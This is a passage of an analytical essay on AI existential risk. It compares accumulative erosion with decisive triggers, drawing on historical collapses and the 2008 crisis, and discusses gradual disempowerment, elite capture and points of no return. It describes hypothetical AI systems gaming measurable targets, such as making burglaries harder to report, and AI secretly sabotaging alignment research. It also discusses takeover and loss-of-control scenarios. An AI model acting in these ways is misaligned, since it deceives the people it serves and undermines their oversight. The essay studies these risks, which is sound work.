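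The objector makes the corresponding mistake of treating whatever happened last as the decisive event. At a stress of 0.30, the fatal shock is 0.45, nearly half of what it takes to destroy a healthy society, and can reasonably be called major. Very close to the threshold, a shock too small to be called major can be fatal. Under the invented rate, shocks of 0.01 or more arrive about ten times a year. A healthy society could survive one a hundred times as large, and would have been through several hundred small ones in the fifty years it took for stress to build up. One of them will probably be the last event before the collapse, simply because they are so frequent. The decisive hypothesis is about abrupt, large-scale events, so it does not cover a disturbance that society had absorbed every few weeks for half a century.

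## What past collapses and crises show about triggers

If erosion works as the model suggests, history should contain societies that fell to shocks no worse than ones they had already survived. Looking for the last event before each collapse won't show whether this happened, because historians can nearly always find one, just as they can point to the assassination at Sarajevo before the First World War.

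Such a discovery is weak evidence that the trigger mattered, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a region has a 20% chance of a serious drought each year, and that droughts don't affect whether its states survive. The chance that at least one drought struck in the five years before any given collapse is still 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Suppose historians will also accept an epidemic, an invasion or a disputed succession as the trigger, and that each of these is as common as drought, is independent of the others and also has no effect on survival. The chance of finding at least one of the four is then about 99%. A researcher who worked backwards from collapses would therefore find a trigger for nearly all of them, even though none had any effect.

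Counting the shocks that did not lead to collapse is more informative. If shocks of the same size bring down weakened societies more often than healthy ones, erosion makes a difference. Equal rates would mean that it doesn't, at least for shocks of that size. The comparison requires a record of all the shocks, including the harmless ones, and a measure of each society's condition that doesn't depend on knowing whether it collapsed.

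### Whether states weaken with age

The largest study of how long states last, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), has no data on shocks. Marten Scheffer, an ecologist at Wageningen University, led both this study and the 2009 paper on early-warning signals. The study examined premodern states using survival analysis, a method for studying deaths in living things and breakdowns in machines. If age made no difference, a state that reached its hundredth year would be as likely to end in that year as it was in its first, and an earlier study of 42 empires had found this pattern.

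Luke Kemp, a co-author, describes the new samples in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). One contained 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and the other contained 291 from Seshat, a historical databank. In both, a state's yearly risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end early because of succession disputes.

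The study doesn't identify triggers. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that the first sample comes from a list of start and end dates, and that he hopes to add the reasons for each ending later. An ending might mean the loss of government and writing, as in Mycenaean Greece, or only a change of rulers in a coup. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge warns users of the list that not all the endings were collapses or disasters.

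Tim Kohler, an archaeologist and another co-author, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers that are effective, or not", depending on a society's internal dynamics. He may be right, but lifespans alone can't show it. The yearly risk that a state ends is roughly the number of serious shocks per year multiplied by the chance that each is fatal. Suppose the risk rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. The state may have lost resilience, so that shocks still come once a decade but the chance that one is fatal has gone from 2% to 6%. But the risk would rise just as much without any loss of resilience if that chance stayed at 2% and shocks came three times as often, perhaps because a rich old state attracts more invaders.

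Two possible biases would also affect this result in opposite ways. Fragile states tend to end first, which leaves the sturdy ones and makes risk appear to fall with age. For instance, if half of all states had a constant yearly risk of 1% and the other half 0.2%, the average risk would drop from 0.6% to about 0.33% over two centuries. Risk rose with age despite any such effect, which makes the rise more impressive. But historians are less likely to notice a state that lasted only five years. Kemp also counted something as a state only if its institutions didn't depend on the ruler's charisma, which could exclude some states that ended with their founders. Leaving out these short-lived states would make young states look safer than they were.

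*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* is a computer simulation of early states. In it, 30% of the states collapse from internal pressures, as a growing elite runs out of opportunities, and growing neighbours annex the rest. All the largest empires collapse internally, since few rivals are big enough to invade them. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they aren't independent evidence of what happened in history, but they do show how a society could collapse without being conquered.

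### Droughts in the American Southwest

The Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest left a much better record of shocks, because they built with timber. The rings in a surviving beam can show the year the tree was felled, and other tree-ring records show how warm and wet each year was. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues used these records to reconstruct yearly building activity and growing conditions for maize, the staple crop, over eight centuries. Archaeologists divide this history into periods, each with its own architecture, pottery and settlements, and each ending in a slump in building.

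Scheffer and colleagues tested for fragility indirectly, by looking for the slow recovery that the tipping model predicts near a threshold. If a society takes longer to recover from a bad year, the amount of building in each year will be more similar to the year before, and the swings around the trend will grow. They removed the long-term trend and measured this similarity in a moving sixty-year window, or a twenty-year window for the shorter series. The similarity rose before four of the five slumps. By comparing the results with 1,000 randomised versions of each series, they estimated the probability of such consistent rises by chance at 0.0038.

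The maize record covers the droughts that ended nothing as well as those that came near the end of a period.

| End of period | Signs of fragility beforehand | Growing conditions for maize |
|---|---|---|
| Basketmaker III, about 700 | Rising | Poor, but some earlier years were worse |
| Pueblo I, about 890 | Rising | Poor, but some earlier years were worse |
| Pueblo II, about 1145 | Rising | Building declined before the drought of the mid-1100s |
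| Early Pueblo III, about 1217 | Rising | Unusually poor |
| Late Pueblo III, about 1285 | Erratic | Sharp downturn |

The first two rows are the best historical evidence here for the accumulative side. Society came through some bad spells for maize but later transformed during milder ones, after signs of fragility had been rising for decades. If poor harvests triggered these transformations, they were not sufficient on their own. In the third row, the drought came too late to have started the decline, which could have come from erosion alone or from a trigger unrelated to climate, such as an outbreak of violence. The study measures only one kind of shock and doesn't establish what the trigger was in any of the five cases.

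The last row favours the objector, because the most dramatic of the five transitions has the least evidence of erosion beforehand. It ended with all the remaining farmers leaving the Four Corners region, whereas in the other transitions people often changed how and where they lived. Scheffer and colleagues found no consistent signs of fragility before it and attribute it to external factors, including climate and pressure from other groups. They add that the series is short and noisy, and that the earlier drought may already have weakened society.

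Signs of fragility appeared even while these societies seemed to be thriving, and the study includes a small model of public opinion that shows how this could happen. Leaving out random disturbances, the model is

A(this year) = tanh(P + c × A(last year)).

Here *A* is the average attitude, which runs from −1 if everyone is content to +1 if everyone wants change. *P* is how serious people think their problems are, *c* is how strongly they conform to one another, and tanh is a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If *c* is 2, a value chosen for illustration, about 2% of people want change when there are no problems. As problems mount, this share rises slowly to about 15% when *P* reaches 0.53, so a survey at that point would still find about 85% of people content. Slightly above that level, discontent spreads until about 99% want change.

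The evidence for fragility is indirect, since people may fell fewer trees for many reasons. Scheffer and colleagues also chose the date of each slump by looking at the graph. A bigger problem is hindsight, which can also mislead people about triggers. Every period they studied ended in a slump, so their data can't show how often the same signs appear without a slump following.

### A small shock to a fragile financial system

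The financial crisis of 2007–09 is the best documented case, partly because investigators could question the people in charge. In testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called it essential to distinguish between triggers, the events or factors that touched off the crisis, and vulnerabilities. In a later speech, Bernanke (2013) described vulnerabilities as existing features of the financial system that amplify and spread the initial shock. His examples include leverage (investing mostly borrowed money) and maturity transformation (funding long-term loans with money that lenders can soon demand back).

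Bernanke identifies losses on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to less creditworthy borrowers, as a trigger. This market was small compared with the financial system it brought down. In *Economic Challenges*, a speech given five months before the testimony, Bernanke (2010) says subprime mortgages were probably less than 1% of the world's financial assets. The losses were smaller still, since lenders usually recover part of even a bad loan.

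Leverage helps explain how such a small shock could do so much damage. Suppose a bank owns assets worth 100 and has borrowed 97 to buy them. If the assets lose 3% of their value, the bank has nothing left of its own, while an investor who had borrowed nothing would be only 3% poorer. To repay its lenders, the bank may have to sell assets quickly, which pushes down prices and causes losses at other banks that own the same assets.

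The crash in technology shares in 2000–01 was a comparable shock that did not cause a crisis. Investors lost trillions of dollars, but the recession that followed was mild and the banking system held. The comparison isn't perfect, because losses on shares fell largely on people who hadn't borrowed to buy them, while many mortgage losses fell on highly leveraged institutions. But who bears a loss is part of what Bernanke means by a vulnerability, and losses of the same size can do very different amounts of damage depending on where in the system they fall.

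Bernanke saw the trigger before the financial crisis but misjudged what it would do. *Bernanke Says He Failed to See Financial Flaws* (Chan, 2010) reports that he told Congress in 2007 that the subprime problem was "likely to be contained", and later admitted that he had failed to recognise the flaws in the system that amplified it.

Bernanke's mistake fits Vredenburgh's model case for accumulated AI risk, in which lending between banks hid their growing weakness. In testimony reported by RTTNews in *Bernanke: Lack Of Regulation Helped Spark Financial Crisis*, he said that some of the largest banks had come to depend on short-term wholesale funding, meaning short loans from other institutions rather than deposits from the public. So the borrowing that helped banks through small shocks may also have made them more vulnerable to a large one, when lenders everywhere wanted their money back.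 If AI systems absorb small disruptions in a similar way, years without a disaster would be weak evidence of resilience.

Vredenburgh also describes how central banks now look for hidden fragility with stress tests, which estimate how a sudden shock would affect a bank and whether the bank could still meet its capital and cash requirements. Repeating the test each year with the same imaginary shock would reveal a loss of resilience before a crisis. She thinks researchers should develop similar ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. But a test covers only the kinds of failure its designers have thought of, and in 2007 the chairman of the Federal Reserve didn't foresee the kinds that followed.

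Even in this case, people disagree about what the trigger was. Bernanke named the downturn in the housing market in his 2010 speech and the losses on subprime mortgages in 2013. RTTNews calls the lack of regulation one of the triggers, although it had existed for years and fits Bernanke's description of a vulnerability much better. Others would choose the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Bernanke also wasn't neutral. Some economists blamed the Federal Reserve's low interest rates for the housing boom, and an account that stresses the fragility of the banks puts less weight on the boom. But the subprime market was small, so the shock was very unlikely to have been enough to cause the crisis on its own. Anyone who disagrees would need to show that a much sturdier system would have failed in the same way.

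### Stresses, triggers and crises

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) generalises Bernanke's distinction to the whole world. In its model, slow-moving stresses combine with one or more fast-moving trigger events to push a global system out of its established equilibrium into a volatile and harmful state. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024, a summary of the paper) gives rising inequality as an example of a stress. In these terms, the growth of leverage was a stress in the financial crisis and the mortgage losses were a trigger.

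A polycrisis is a set of entangled crises in different systems. Lawrence and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. One stress can weaken several systems at once, as climate change can damage both harvests and coastal cities. A crisis in one system can set off a crisis in another. Crises in different systems can also feed back into one another, as when unemployment causes unrest and the unrest drives away employers. The 2008 financial crisis combined with tight oil supplies and long-standing strains on food production, leading to bankruptcies, higher food prices and political unrest around the world.

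The domino route makes it harder to single out one event as the final trigger. When a banking crisis sets off a food crisis, which then sets off a revolt, an economist treats the food crisis as an outcome, while a political scientist treats it as a trigger. In Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario, a power cut similarly causes a market crash, which causes riots. An objector who calls one of these events decisive has to explain why the events next to it are not, and coming last in the chain is a weak reason.

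The model can't show that every collapse needs a trigger, though, because Lawrence and colleagues define a global crisis as having one. A society that declined under stress alone would not fit the definition. The outcome they define is also much milder than an existential catastrophe, because a system can be in a volatile and harmful state for some years and then settle down.

### Whether a collapse would be permanent

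The objector's strongest point is that none of these cases was an existential catastrophe. Kemp notes that many communities survived full collapses and even prospered afterwards, and that losing a predatory state wasn't necessarily bad for its subjects. The Pueblo farmers who left the Four Corners moved to places further south and southeast, and the world's banks are still in business. The objector can therefore accept that erosion and an ordinary shock together bring societies down, but argue that people recover from such collapses, and that a final trigger, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, would still be needed to prevent recovery.

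Kemp and his co-authors lend some support to Kasirzadeh's reply about global interconnection. In a passage quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they suggest that instability in a superpower such as the United States could set off a domino effect across borders.

But a global collapse need not be permanent. Most of the world recovered from the COVID-19 pandemic and the financial crisis, partly because its connections also carried vaccines and emergency loans. A severe enough collapse would break many of the connections that spread it. Regions that could no longer trade or communicate would be poorer but less exposed to one another's failures, and some might begin to rebuild.

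Kasirzadeh could make a better reply by pointing out that the people in these cases had help or refuge from outside. The Pueblo farmers could move elsewhere, and the banks could borrow from the Federal Reserve, which acted as a lender of last resort (Bernanke, 2012). The Federal Reserve could do that because the crisis hadn't destroyed the government behind it. If erosion had weakened every country and institution at once, there would be no stable place to move to and no sound lender to borrow from, so past recoveries would be a poor guide to what would happen next.

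The historical record is also bound to look reassuring. A collapse that killed everyone would have left nobody to write its history, and a permanent global collapse would have prevented the modern societies in which researchers compile lists of collapsed states. Humanity's recovery from every collapse so far is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that it would recover from another.

Neither point shows that recovery would fail. Recovery might take centuries without outside help, but a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if recovery never comes. The stable collapsed state in the tipping model is one way that could happen, but none of the cases shows a whole world stuck in one. Until there is evidence that something would prevent survivors from ever rebuilding, the objector can accept that ordinary shocks bring down fragile societies and still ask what would make the collapse permanent.

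## Whether humans could lose control without a final takeover

Survivors of a collapse may rebuild, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would stop them. A permanent loss of control may be easier to explain without a collapse. Factories would keep running, parliaments would keep meeting and people might even live well, but they would have lost the power to change their civilisation's direction, including the power to undo that loss.

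Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could cause this loss of power without attacking anyone. Kulveit is a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and his co-authors include the machine learning researchers David Krueger and David Duvenaud. Gradual disempowerment, as they call it, involves no collapse, so the objector now has to argue that the missing event is a takeover. On this view, people would notice that they were losing control and take it back unless AI systems stopped them by force or fraud.

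### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why large institutions do roughly what people want. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, which gives some influence even to people who can't vote. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms pay people because they need workers, and they make what people like because people have wages to spend. If AI could do nearly all the work for less, firms would spend the money on machines, and households would have less to spend at the firms that used to serve them. A firm that kept people in charge out of loyalty would decide more slowly than its rivals and might go bankrupt.

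Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and they may refuse if their relatives are in the crowd. An automated police force would not have that reason to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that depends less on its people to rentier states, which live off oil or similar income instead of taxes. Citizens of rentier states tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use this income to keep powerful people loyal.

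The comparison has limits, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them. Political habits can evidently last after the economic need for them has gone, though both examples come from states that still need most of their other citizens. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion but doubts that taxes matter much for representation. He thinks people's ability to rebel or stop working matters more.

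The cultural part of the argument is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a creed that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. This roughly limited how harmful a lasting creed could be. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas by themselves, a creed could keep spreading even as it harmed its human followers.

### How one loss leads to another

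Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on the state to protect people from the economy, or on voters to protect them from the state, can backfire. Suppose machines take most jobs and the government taxes the profits to pay everyone an income. The income keeps people fed, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it. If the government also regulates AI propaganda, it gains some influence over what those citizens hear.

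The influences could also run the other way. People start out with money, votes and a culture that mostly values human life, and they could use each to defend the others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the connections between these systems are neutral; money, for example, can buy good laws or bad ones. They argue that the process has a direction because companies, governments and individuals all have the same incentive to rely less on people, which gives them an advantage over their competitors. If that incentive is weaker than they suppose, the case for a downward spiral is weaker too.

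"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that humans could lose control without an abrupt event, though it doesn't rule one out. AI could spread "without necessarily any acute jumps in capabilities", and no system would need to plan a grab for power. The paper makes a stronger claim about permanence, describing the result as an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence" and elsewhere as "global and permanent".

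The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, which is milder, people stay rich or get richer while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues count even the milder form as an enormous loss of human potential, but whether it is one depends on what the AI systems do with their influence. Handing a decision to someone wiser is often sensible. A patient benefits from giving up control to a surgeon, for example, partly because the arrangement is temporary.

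### Christiano's slow ending

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already described a slow failure as well as a sudden one in *What failure looks like* (2019). Kulveit and colleagues quote the central idea, that machine learning will make us better at getting what we can measure, which could cause "a slow-rolling catastrophe".

Suppose a city asks its AI systems to reduce the number of reported burglaries. They can do this by catching burglars or by making burglaries harder to report. If the second is easier, the figures improve without the city becoming any safer. Officials might notice this in one department. But if schools, banks, newspapers and the officials' own advisers all worked this way, people would have trouble finding out how things were really going. The systems would be doing what they were rewarded for, and they would never have to seize the city.

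Christiano's slow ending overlaps with gradual disempowerment, but it depends on AI systems pursuing poor substitutes for what people want. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on institutions that no longer need people, and they say getting each AI system to follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

### Whether the last step needs misaligned AI

Many readers disagree with that last claim. On their view, removing people from decisions does harm only if whatever replaces them decides badly. If everyone's AI systems faithfully served their owners, the owners could ask whether they were losing control, get a true answer and act on it. The process would end in disaster only if the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its users didn't share. Misaligned AI is the traditional worry, so gradual disempowerment would be a slow form of a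 familiar risk.

One reply is that an AI system can be faithful to an institution without being faithful to any person. A tax authority's AI might do exactly what the tax authority needs, even when the minister nominally in charge would prefer something else. Institutions already behave like this to some extent, and a new chief executive often finds that the company dictates what they do. But anyone who gives this reply has to explain why ministers and executives, who can see this happening, don't have the AI systems changed to serve them personally. Perhaps parliaments and courts would stop them, since a state whose machinery obeyed one person would be a dictatorship.

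The objection also doesn't show that a takeover is necessary, even if every convincing version of the story does need misaligned AI. Misalignment is a fact about a system's goals, while a takeover is an event, and the table separates the two.

| | Somebody seizes power | Nobody seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| **AI has goals its users don't share** | An AI system overthrows human control | AI systems pursue poor measures of what people want, with full permission |
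| **AI does what its users want** | A group of people stages a coup with obedient AI | A few owners or institutions become too powerful to challenge through ordinary business |

If gradual disempowerment needs misaligned AI, it belongs in the top row. It belongs in the left-hand column only if it needs a takeover, and the objector can't show that from misalignment alone. The city's burglary statistics, for example, can go wrong for thirty years without a coup.

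A better version of the objection is that the top right-hand box describes an unstable situation. AI systems in that box are too badly aligned to look after people's interests but behave well enough not to seize power when they could, and they would have to stay that way for decades. Meanwhile, people could put millions of capable AI researchers to work on alignment, and would presumably solve the problem. If they failed because the AI systems were secretly sabotaging the research, this would be the traditional scenario again.

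This is a good reason to think a slow ending is less likely than a sudden one, but it isn't conclusive, because people have to want the repair. A company whose customers enjoy flattery has little reason to sell them an AI system that tells them hard truths, and governments sometimes choose advisers who agree with them. AI systems could then give people what they ask for each day and leave them, after forty years, in a situation they would never have chosen. It is reasonable to call that misalignment, but not a takeover.

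### Power kept by a few people

Perhaps ordinary people would lose their influence but the process would stop there, leaving a small elite in control. When wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the machines, and they could use AI to invest their money as shrewdly as any machine would. Presidents and the heads of AI companies would have the same advantage, and there might be few enough of them to strike a deal if they saw their own power slipping.

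The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced for a related reason. In his response to the paper, which thezvi quotes, he expects that AI systems in different countries won't collude much and thinks checks and balances are more likely. thezvi replies that the argument never relied on collusion. He expects people to give up control of AI systems because uncontrolled systems earn more, and he argues that competition between those systems would not protect humans, just as checks and balances among humans have not kept monkeys safe.

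That reply answers Cowen but doesn't fully answer the point about owners. An owner can let an AI system trade without supervision and still collect the profits. For owners to lose out as a class, something has to separate them from their property. A state that no longer needed them might stop enforcing their claims to it. Supervision might also be so expensive that owners who insisted on it fell behind.

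How far firms that keep people in charge would fall behind depends on whether they bear the expense once or every year. Suppose two groups of firms start out equally rich, and only one, the careful group, keeps people in charge. If this costs the careful group a tenth of its wealth once, and both groups grow equally fast afterwards, its share of their combined wealth drops from 50% to 47% and stays there. If it instead holds the careful group's growth to 8% a year while the other group grows by 10%, the careful group's share falls to 29% after fifty years and 14% after a hundred. After fifty years the careful group would also be about 47 times as rich as when it started, so its members might not feel that anything had gone wrong.

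Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is over which of these two cases is more accurate. People who expect a one-time cost think that owners need to make AI trustworthy only once, after which it can help keep its successors trustworthy. Those who expect a continuing cost think that every new generation of AI will need expensive checks that others are willing to skip. Nobody has measured which view is closer to the truth. But even the second case assumes that people in the careful half of the economy never use their votes or money to restrain the other half, which they could easily do in the early years.

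If a small elite did keep control, the objector would be right that humanity had not lost control to AI, but the outcome might well still be an existential catastrophe for everyone else. A few thousand people could rule forever with the help of automated police, and they could reach that position without a takeover, by owning shares in the right companies.

### Kings and rebels

The British monarchy shows how rulers can lose real power while keeping formal power. The country's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how the revenue is spent. Human ministers could end up in the same position, signing whatever AI systems prepare.

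However, force helped put English kings in this position. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later monarchs knew this, which must have made it easier for them to give way. If AI followed the same pattern, it would defeat some governments by force and the rest would then surrender peacefully, which would still be a takeover.

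England may be an extreme case. Blockmans (2004), in *Limitations to Monarchical Power*, writes that up to the seventeenth century it probably had the most violent attacks on kings and the people around them in western Europe. By contrast, he writes, no such attacks occurred in the old German Empire. The German emperors still ended up weak, though wars with their own princes contributed substantially.

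The later part of the British story looks much more like drift. In 1708 Queen Anne refused her assent to a bill, and no monarch has refused since. No law abolished the royal veto, and nobody at the time could have known that she would be the last to use it. So a power can lapse without anyone taking it, but in Britain this happened after earlier fights had made clear who would win the next one. With AI, bankruptcies might have the same effect as those fights, because companies could learn from them that keeping people in charge is bad for business.

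Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without much opposition, and for including feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that would slow the slide. Workers have resisted new machines before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely.

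He is right that a smooth slide is implausible. But he also says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, which suggests that they lost. Future rebels might do worse, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government with advanced surveillance could predict unrest and stop it before it became dangerous.

A revolt would be an abrupt event, and the objector might call it the missing takeover. Whether it is one depends on when it happens. If the rebels could have won, their defeat is a real turning point. But if the army and the power stations have run without people for twenty years, the rebels probably never had a chance. Their defeat then gives the government no new power and only shows everyone that people had already lost control.

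### A point of no return that nobody notices

People may lose the ability to recover their influence long before they feel powerless. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people start with 100 points of influence over their institutions and lose five a year. Winning it back would take a six-year political campaign, which fails if influence drops below 40 before it is finished. Influence reaches 40 in year twelve, so the last chance to start is year six, when people still have 70 points. Someone who checks in year ten could wrongly conclude that there is still time, because influence is at 50, still above 40.

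Year six is the point of no return only because of how long the remedy takes, so people living through it would see an ordinary year, and might even see a good one. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation spreads and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. Workers who judged the danger by their wages would therefore feel safest just before wages collapsed.

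Humans can also lose control while appearing to keep it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in the everyday use of language models, suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If the humans in those teams adopt the assistants' judgements as their own, and the teams outperform everyone else, important work could drift away from human values while humans still seem to be doing it. In the study, whether deference is harmful depends partly on whether it gives people a false picture of the world or values that aren't really theirs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about armed forces, where control might slip in steps too small for anyone to detect until commanders had given up their authority.

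Some people think the gap between humans losing control and dying could be long. The AI researcher Davidad, whom thezvi quotes, put human extinction ten to twenty years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five. thezvi doesn't rule out that the loss of control has already happened. These are guesses, and it is hard to see what observation would disprove a claim about when control is lost, since the world can look the same before and after the point of no return.

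Passing such a point is "decisive" only in that it settles the outcome. It is hardly an event, let alone an abrupt and large one. An objector who says that the trigger was year six is using "trigger" for a date that people could work out only afterwards, rather than for something like a war or a blackout.

The example gives the point of no return a more exact date than it would really have. The chance of recovery would be slightly smaller in year seven than in year five, and a lucky election might still restore human control in year nine. The point of no return is then a period of years over which the chance of recovery falls. This makes it even less like a trigger, but it also makes it harder to call the loss of control permanent, because a small chance of recovery each year adds up. With a 2% chance every year, people would have an 87% chance of regaining control within a century.

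### What a scenario has to specify

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, even without an acute disaster. It distinguishes this sharply from dependence on AI and from a temporary loss of control. The paper explains that the burden of proof is heavy, because people must have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

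They also separate the total probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

*E* is extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, and *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI. The probability of *E* has two parts, the probability that *E* happens with *C* and the probability that it happens without *C*. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that nobody may leave out the second part without explicitly assuming that it is zero. An objector who says that *E* always requires a final disaster is making that assumption. If the first part were 2% and the second 1%, to use invented figures, leaving out the second would mean ignoring a third of the risk. But the second part also includes a bloodless AI coup, so a scenario meant to show humans losing control without a final takeover has to rule out such a coup as well as a catastrophe.

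An account of how humans could lose control without a final takeover needs to specify who loses which power, why they can't take it back, and why nobody had to seize it. "Humanity loses control" is too vague about who loses what, because voters, shareholders and presidents hold different powers and could lose them at different times.

Two rival countries rely on AI for nearly all their revenue and for their armed forces. Data centres have taken over much of the farmland, and food is getting expensive. Voters in one country elect a party that promises to give some of the land back to farmers. The finance ministry's AI systems report, truthfully, that this would cut revenue by a third and let the rival pull ahead in weapons. The new government drops the plan, and so do the next three.

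In one scenario, voters and ministers can no longer return land and energy to human use, even though ministers could still sign the order. Nobody seized that power from them. Each ministry adopted AI because it worked, and the systems gave honest advice. The systems may not even be misaligned, since they answered the question the government asked.

It is hardest to explain why people couldn't take the power back. A strike is useless when nobody needs the strikers' work. Switching off the machines would stop food deliveries as well as the data centres. People may also have lost the skills to manage without AI, because few would train for jobs they expected machines to take, and Kulveit and colleagues think this would begin well before the machines were ready. These obstacles are serious, but a patient government could get round them by training farmers and engineers for a decade before it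 switched anything off. Competition with the rival country prevents it from waiting that long, but the rival has the same problem, so the two governments could agree to return the land together and neither would fall behind. Anyone who argues that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain why the two countries would never agree to this, whoever governs them and however expensive food becomes.

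## When erosion helps to produce the trigger

The two rival countries might go to war before they agreed on anything. The objector could then call the war a final trigger, but it would have grown out of the same competition that had been weakening both countries. This would be a hybrid pathway, and the objector's first premise, that accumulated harms only lower resilience, would be false in this case.

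This doesn't settle the argument in Kasirzadeh's favor, though, because every trigger has causes, including the triggers in classic takeover stories. If AI companies race each other, skip their safety tests and build a superintelligence that kills everyone, the race helped to cause the catastrophe, but nobody would call it accumulative for that reason. To judge a hybrid pathway, one has to know how erosion affected both the trigger and the society that the trigger struck.

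### What erosion can do

Erosion can make a trigger more likely, make a given trigger do more damage, or stop people from responding to the damage. For example, criminals who have learned to control millions of household devices make an attack on the power grid more likely. Hospitals that can no longer work without AI systems lose more patients when the power fails. If people have stopped believing official announcements, they may ignore the rationing plan that would have kept the water pumps running.

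*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces routes of this kind from ordinary AI systems to dangers researchers already worried about. For example, an AI arms race between two nuclear powers could turn military and raise the chance of a first strike. Some risk factors reduce people's ability to respond to a catastrophe. In a pandemic, quarantines, masks and mass vaccination depend on public trust, and misinformation about COVID-19 spread widely on social media. Polarised parliaments also find it harder to pass laws against any danger.

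Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map possible causes but don't estimate how strong any of them is. They mostly leave out AI's benefits and don't try to assess whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall. An AI system that helped design a vaccine in a week might prevent more deaths than distrust of vaccines would cause.

The effect on damage is easiest to see where machines act faster than people can step in. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that the failure causes harm. The second probability depends on how much of the process runs without human checks. In 2012 a faulty algorithm at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. A human trader could have made the same kind of mistake, but would have traded too slowly to lose that much before a colleague noticed.

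Damage also depends on whether safeguards fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about AI alignment, where researchers layer several imperfect protections in the hope that at least one will hold. It applies to societies too. Suppose a country has three safeguards against a blackout turning into a famine, and each fails one time in ten, independently of the others. All three fail together one time in a thousand. If all three come to rely on the same AI model and always fail under the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, which is a hundred times as often, even though each safeguard is as reliable as before.

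Sienicki and Sienicki call this kind of shared weakness common-mode failure and distinguish it from a cascade, in which one service fails because another has. They warn that simultaneous failures are not enough to demonstrate a cascade. The difference matters for repairs, because giving each hospital a different AI model would not help a hospital that had lost electricity.

### A war in numbers

Suppose a healthy world has a 10% chance of a major war this century, and such a war has a 0.5% chance of being terminal, meaning humanity never recovers. The risk of a terminal war is then 0.05%. Now suppose erosion doubles the chance of war to 20%, because AI has made rival governments more afraid of each other. It also raises the chance that the war is terminal to 30%, because countries have less to rebuild with and trust each other too little to help. The risk of a terminal war is now 6%, which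 is 120 times as high. The greater likelihood of war accounts for a factor of 2, and its greater harmfulness for a factor of 60.

These numbers are invented. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 per century, so a starting point of one in 2,000 is not outlandish, but the 30% has no such support.

The factor of 60 covers both damage and failed recovery. It could arise if erosion raised the chance that a war wrecks the world economy from 5% to 60%, and the chance that the survivors then never rebuild from 10% to 50%. The second increase is harder to believe, since survivors of past collapses usually rebuilt. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an argument that an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation is possible but extremely improbable. A reader who accepts this might put the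 chance that a war ends the eroded world at 1% instead of 30%. The combined risk is then 0.2%, only four times the original, and likelihood and harmfulness contribute equally to the rise.

Even in the original example, the factor of 2 matters more than it seems. In the eroded world, cutting the chance of war from 20% back to 10% would lower the risk by three percentage points, from 6% to 3%. In an otherwise healthy world, the same cut would lower the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, because people would be more likely to recover from a war.

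### Whether the trigger was enough by itself

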